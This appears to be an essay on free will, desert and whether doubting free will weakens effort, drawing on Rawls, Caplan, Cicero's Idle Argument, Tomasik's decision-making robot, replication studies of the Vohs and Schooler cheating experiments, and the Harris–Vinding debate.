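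The biologist Jerry Coyne agrees that brains, looks and family are all undeserved advantages. He concludes that society should give everyone the same chance to succeed, though he does not expect equal outcomes. This position is unstable if perseverance is also an undeserved advantage, because giving the same chance to people who lack it would mean making up for that lack. Once society had offset every unchosen difference, including differences in character, little except luck would remain to make outcomes unequal.

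Filice, in *Success & Luck*, takes a more moderate view. He is an American professor whose parents were peasant farmers and later factory workers. He worked hard, but thinks he was lucky in his parents, his schools and his capacity for self-discipline. He therefore considers honest success legitimate but mostly undeserved, and suggests that if 90% of it is undeserved, successful people should be more willing to share. He did not measure the 90%, and probably no one could divide a career into percentages of luck and effort, because each affects the other. He could still argue for sharing without the figure, as long as luck plays a large part.

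### Holding poor people responsible

The economist Bryan Caplan defends the opposite view in an Econlib post written after a debate about poverty in 2019. He gives the example of a husband who cheats on his wife and says in his defence that his father did the same. Caplan thinks almost nobody would accept this excuse, and concludes that a disadvantaged background does little to reduce blame. He believes that much poverty results from impulsive behaviour, such as heavy drinking, unprotected sex and laziness, and that such behaviour deserves condemnation even if nobody plans the consequences.

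His example is a reminder that people rarely accept a bad upbringing as a complete excuse. It is less useful for judging poor people, because being poor is not a wrong like infidelity. Some people are poor because they drank too much, but others because they are ill, their employer closed or they were born to poor parents. Even if a father's drinking made his family poor, his children are not to blame.

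Caplan also thinks that "privilege" has no interesting moral implications. He admits he had many unearned advantages and says he would be even prouder of his success if he had grown up homeless in Haiti. But this suggests that people earn more credit for the same achievement when they start with less. If so, they plausibly also deserve less blame for the same failure.

One commenter pointed out that Caplan writes about how strongly genes influence traits such as impulsivity, yet blames people for those traits as if they had chosen them. Others criticised his proposal to recover the cost of government help for poor children from their parents' future pensions. If the parents are too impulsive to think ahead, a penalty decades later is unlikely to change what they do. The proposal might still save taxpayers money, but that would not show that the parents deserve the penalty.

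### Paying people more without saying they deserve it

A society that gave up the idea of deserved income would still have reasons to pay some people more than others, such as providing incentives. Suppose Elena and Tom will have £20,000 each if Elena does not train, and £70,000 between them if she does. She will train only if she can keep at least £40,000. If the money is to be divided equally, she will not train, and each will have £20,000. Letting her keep £40,000 leaves Tom with £30,000.

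Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, so it supports the second arrangement. It does not support giving Elena £50,000 if £40,000 is enough to make her train. A hard determinist can accept this reasoning, since incentives work by influencing choices, whether or not those choices are free in the sense needed to deserve praise.

Another reason is entitlement. If the rules promise qualified electricians £40,000 and Elena qualifies, Rawls thinks she has a right to the money, whatever explains her perseverance. He compares this to a match in which the better team loses through bad luck. People may say the losers deserved to win, but the winners are still entitled to the championship.

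Nozick goes further and argues that Elena is entitled to her abilities, and to whatever she gains from them by fair exchange, even if she deserves neither. Rawls agrees that her abilities are hers, but thinks that how much of the gain she may keep depends on whether the rules are fair to everyone. Denying that Elena deserves her income does not settle this dispute, because neither argument depends on her deserving it. Nor does it answer Caplan's question of whether a friend who grew up poor may take $100 from your wallet. The friend may not, because the money is yours under the existing rules, but this does not show how much tax those rules should require.

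## Whether doubting free will weakens effort

Elena kept studying after failing her first exam, partly because of an upbringing she did not choose. Someone who accepts this might wonder why they should try, since their own effort will also have causes they did not choose. Philosophers were arguing about a version of this worry more than two thousand years ago.

### The Idle Argument

Cicero's *De Fato*, written in 44 BC and translated by H. Rackham in 1942, includes an argument about a sick man:

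1. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
2. If he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Chrysippus, who believed that fate governs everything, rejected the first two steps. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. Likewise, the sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, in which case the call is as fated as the recovery.

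The argument works only if fatalism is true. Suppose instead that nine in ten patients with his illness recover if they see a doctor, and two in ten if they don't. In a deterministic world, the past already settles who will see a doctor and who will recover, but those figures are still an excellent reason to see one.

Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, also thought the Idle Argument careless. He argued instead that if earlier causes bring everything about, nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded that earlier causes do not bring everything about. His argument resembles the modern Consequence Argument, and Chrysippus's point about the doctor does not answer it. Chrysippus shows that calling the doctor affects the man's recovery, but not that the call was up to him. To decide whether to call, though, the man only needs to know that calling makes a difference.

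### Choice as a physical process

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around AD 200, made a similar argument about deliberation. He claimed that if the Stoics were right, people who deliberate would have to do exactly what they would have done without deliberating (Hildebrandt 2022, *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*). But deliberation is one of the causes of what people do, so without it they might well have done something else.

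The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary robot called Willy, who can greet his experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. Each day, Willy's program uses a fixed procedure to assign random-looking weights to greetings, bunny smiles and smashing noises. Willy then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. After he breaks two jars, the experimenter adds a large penalty for being scolded, and Willy stops breaking them.

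On day 50 she leaves for a conference in Germany. Here are Willy's expected rewards that day, and what they would have been if she had stayed and was certain to scold him for breaking the jar:

| Action | Experimenter away | Experimenter present |
|---|---|---|
| Greet her | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Feed the bunny | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Break the jar | 1.11 | −10.77 |

With the experimenter away, Willy breaks the jar. His program and circumstances determined this in advance, but they did so through the comparison he made. If she had stayed, the same comparison would have led him to greet her. He could not have skipped the comparison just because its result was already determined, since there would have been no result without it.

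Tomasik owes this approach to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Thou Art Physics*, which Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky accepts that physics determines people's choices, but says this physics includes weighing options, feeling tempted and trying to do better, and that nothing outside this process overrides it. Tomasik thinks determinism makes people feel helpless when they imagine themselves as souls trapped in a machine they cannot steer, but if a person is the machine, its choices are that person's own.

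In a deterministic world, only one of the options Willy compares can happen. Tomasik says the others are possibilities that a decision-maker imagines in order to choose. When people talk about making the future better, they mean better than the future they predict another choice would have led to. They can make such predictions without knowing whether they could have acted otherwise in the sense that van Inwagen thinks determinism rules out.

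LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality, describes the question of free will as "fully and completely dissolved" by such an account. That is reasonable if the question is why anyone should deliberate, but it goes too far if the question is whether anyone deserves blame. Tomasik agrees with Galen Strawson that nobody is ultimately responsible for who they are, but thinks this makes no practical difference because penalties can still discourage crime. Someone who doubts that anyone deserves blame can accept everything Tomasik says about Willy.

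### When the belief is one of the causes

If effort affects what happens, so do people's beliefs about effort. Someone who wrongly concludes from determinism that trying is pointless may stop trying, and that will cause harm.

Hildebrandt thinks Alexander's best argument is about this risk. We cannot be sure whether determinism is true. If it is true and we reject it, Alexander says, our only mistake is a false belief, because we will still do what we were always going to do. If it is false and we accept it, we may become lazy and fail to do good things that were in our power. He concludes that it is safer not to believe in determinism.

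However, if believing in determinism makes people lazy, it does harm even if determinism is true, since a child can still drown because somebody didn't make the effort to help. If the belief doesn't make people lazy, Alexander has shown no danger, whether or not determinism is true. His argument therefore depends on how the belief affects people. Hildebrandt thinks few people would conclude that their actions make no difference, but that some might doubt whether they control themselves in a way that makes effort worthwhile. The Stoics could also argue that the belief does some good, since people may be happier if they learn to want what happens anyway.

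Doubting free will is different from lacking self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own abilities. An electrician might think free will is an illusion and still be certain that she can rewire a house. Benji, the twin in Waller's story who has never managed to quit smoking, might firmly believe in free will and still expect to fail again. Losing self-efficacy would clearly threaten a person's practical agency, but whether doubting free will causes that loss is an open question.

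Saul Smilansky thinks doubting free will is dangerous enough that most people's belief in it should be left alone. He agrees with the sceptics that nobody has ultimate control over what they do, but fears the effects if everyone took this to heart. People facing temptation would know that, whatever they did, they could later say they ultimately couldn't help it. They might also feel less remorse for their wrongs and less pride in what they had worked for. Most people already believe in a kind of free will that he thinks does not exist, so he is not proposing that anyone invent a lie.

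Sceptics such as Caruso and Pereboom reply that losing belief in free will could also do good, by weakening the desire for revenge and the comforting idea that people get what they deserve. Why Evolution Is True's *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences of giving up belief in free will* (2022) adds that losing the belief may increase empathy. Keeping it also harms people if courts impose harsh sentences because of it. And if people stop trying because they confuse determinism with fatalism, someone can explain the difference to them. *Don't Forget About Me* calls this kind of harm "demoralization by determinism" and treats it as avoidable.

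Smilansky can answer that many people will make the mistake however often philosophers correct it. Psychologists have tried to test this by telling people that free will does not exist and observing what they do.

### The cheating experiments

Vohs and Schooler reported the best-known results in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008). In their first experiment, 30 students read a passage by the scientist Francis Crick. Some read that free will is an illusion, while the others read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will. All of them then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with about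 10 times for the others.

In this experiment, a student who did nothing counted as cheating, so the passage might have made people passive instead of dishonest. In the second experiment, with 122 students, cheating required action. Some students spent a minute on each of 15 statements against free will, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". They then answered test questions, marked and shredded their own answers, and were supposed to take a dollar for each correct one. On average, they took more money than the other groups, including groups whose answers the experimenters marked.

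The second result was weaker than its fame suggests. In corrected statistics that Vohs and Schooler later released, the overall difference between the five groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), although a planned comparison between the determinism group and the other four was (p = 0.01). Because students shredded their answers, the researchers knew only how much each group took in total, and one or two large thefts could have raised a group's average.

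A project to repeat 100 psychology studies included the first experiment, and this time the passage changed neither belief in free will nor cheating. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues then ran five studies, three of which measured cheating, with 2,499 people in total. They describe their efforts to reproduce the original results as "largely unsuccessful".

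Another failed replication is more relevant to effort. People usually slow down after making a mistake, a sign that they are adjusting their behaviour. An earlier experiment found that they slowed down less after reading an argument against free will. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* reports that the same passage again weakened people's belief in free will but had no detectable effect on how much they slowed down.

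### What 145 experiments found

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, who had helped run the original cheating experiments, was one of the researchers. The table gives the average effects of messages against free will, in standard deviations. The last column shows the estimates after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, using two different methods:

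| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
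| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The messages only slightly changed what people said they believed. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, there is about a 58% chance that a random person who read such a message would score lower on belief in free will than one who did not. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated differences in belief of 1.20 and 1.46 for the original cheating experiments, four or five times as large.

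The apparent effect on antisocial behaviour, before correction, came mostly from small studies, while larger ones tended to find nothing. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so small published studies can exaggerate an effect or suggest one that doesn't exist. The corrections are meant to estimate what a very precise study would find. They are unreliable for cheating, conformity and punishment because there were so few experiments on these outcomes.

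These results give little support to the fear that reading one article against free will makes people dishonest, and they do not support the sceptics' hope that it makes people less punitive. One study found that such texts changed professional judges' beliefs about free will but not their judgements.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone stopped believing in free will for good. The messages' effect on belief had weakened by the end of a session, and no participant spent years among people who rejected free will. The messages also reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by about as much as belief in free will. Even if they had changed behaviour, it would have been hard to tell which change in belief was responsible.

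Few of the researchers studied effort. Only one of the published experiments that Genschow and colleagues list measured self-control, and none followed people to see whether they finished a course or stuck to a plan. Genschow and colleagues searched only for studies up to August 2019. Tomasik, writing before these results, accepted that people told they have no free will act less responsibly. The evidence for this now looks much weaker, but a lasting effect on perseverance remains possible.

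### What goes with believing in free will

Other researchers measure how strongly people already believe in free will and test whether this correlates with how they behave and how well their lives go. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Two Japanese-Translated Scales of the Free Will and Determinism-Plus Scale* reports that stronger believers tend to have more self-control, do better in their studies and at work, and be more satisfied with life. *Free to be Healthy?* reports that they also tend to behave more healthily.

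We would expect these correlations if the belief helps people make an effort. But people whose efforts usually succeed may find it easier to believe that they are in control, and a secure childhood could lead to both success and the belief. The correlations alone cannot separate these explanations.

Belief in free will is also associated with less attractive attitudes. According to *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*, people who believe more strongly in free will are more likely to blame victims for their bad luck. Nadelhoffer and colleagues mention research by Mercier and others linking the belief to greater acceptance of economic inequality. Genschow and colleagues say that believers are also more likely to favour retributive punishment and to think that people generally get what they deserve.

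These findings fit the sceptics' suspicion that belief in free will makes it easier to overlook other people's disadvantages. But like the evidence for the belief's benefits, they are only correlations. Someone who already thinks the world is just has a reason to believe that the poor could have chosen better, so the belief in free will may be the result and not the cause. It would be inconsistent to accept the correlation with victim-blaming as proof of harm but reject the correlation with self-control as proof of benefit.

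### Trading places with a murderer

The neuroscientist Sam Harris hopes that rejecting free will can make people more compassionate. In his 2012 book *Free Will*, he discusses two murderers whose behaviour sickens him. He argues that if he traded places with one of them "atom for atom", he would be that man, with no extra part of him left to see the world differently or resist the urge to hurt people.

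In *Better Will*, Vinding accepts that people are entirely physical, but objects that Harris keeps comparing us with people who lack important abilities. Vinding argues that we could equally imagine Harris trading places with an exceptionally kind person who has learned to resist selfish impulses. Harris would then be that person, and part of him *would* be able to resist such impulses. Vinding thinks most people already have some of this ability and can develop more.

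He compares it to basketball. If you traded places with a newborn baby, you could not throw a ball, but it would be misleading to conclude that adults are no better at basketball than babies, even though the bodies of both obey the same physical laws. Vinding similarly objects to Harris's descriptions of people as clockwork or "biochemical" puppets, because clocks and puppets cannot plan, learn or respond to reasons.

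Vinding's objection does not weaken Harris's case against taking credit for not being a murderer. If you would have been a saint with a saint's brain and history, your own decency also depends on causes you did not choose. The objection does show that we cannot learn how much people can do with the abilities they have by imagining trading places with someone. Harris himself accepts that people can, to differing degrees, follow their long-term goals instead of their immediate desires.

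Vinding thinks whether we can improve our will matters more than whether it is free. Someone who knows that one drink makes them want another can decline the first. Someone who often gives in to temptation can agree to a penalty for each lapse. Both use what they know about the causes of their behaviour to change it, which would be impossible if determinism made effort useless. But people start out with unequal ability to use such methods, and someone who has failed many times may need help trying one for the first time.

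### Being lenient and still making an effort

Tom gave up his electrician's course after failing one exam, because his parents had taught him that failure was a reason to stop. A friend who knows this might not blame him at all. If the college offers him another place, he still has to compare his options and decide whether to go back, even though his upbringing explains why he left last time. That comparison will be among the causes of what he does.

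The explanation can even help him. If he knows that he tends to quit after a setback, he can find someone to study with and agree on a plan for what to do if he fails again. Tomasik similarly recommends that people judge their efforts from where they are, by asking whether they took a "small, feasible next step", and not blame themselves for a harsh start.

Tomasik applies the same idea to obesity, citing an estimate that it is 77% heritable. Like the heritability of self-control, that figure does not show how much a person's effort can achieve. His better reason for leniency is that feeling guilty about something very hard to change does little good and may do harm.

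Being lenient about the past can still conflict with making an effort now, because every decision soon becomes part of the past. If Tom knows on Thursday that he will forgive himself on Friday for missing a class, he may find it easier to stay at home. This is a small-scale version of Smilansky's worry about excuses. Tom can avoid self-hatred and still treat the missed class as a problem to fix, but doing both takes some discipline.

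The attitudes can also conflict when one person depends on another. Suppose a friend has failed to repay you three times, and you know he grew up in a home where nobody kept promises. You can feel no resentment and still refuse a fourth loan. But if you stop expecting anything of him, you treat him as someone to manage, which P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude. You may also make him less reliable, because other people's expectations influence what he does.

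People who demand a lot of themselves face the opposite temptation. Someone who escaped poverty through hard work may conclude that anyone else could have done the same. Harris's thought experiment helps correct this, because trading places with another person would mean taking on their abilities and history as well as their problems. A teacher who overcame a difficult childhood has to find out what a pupil with a similar childhood can manage, and what help would let him manage more, rather than assume that he can meet every deadline or none.
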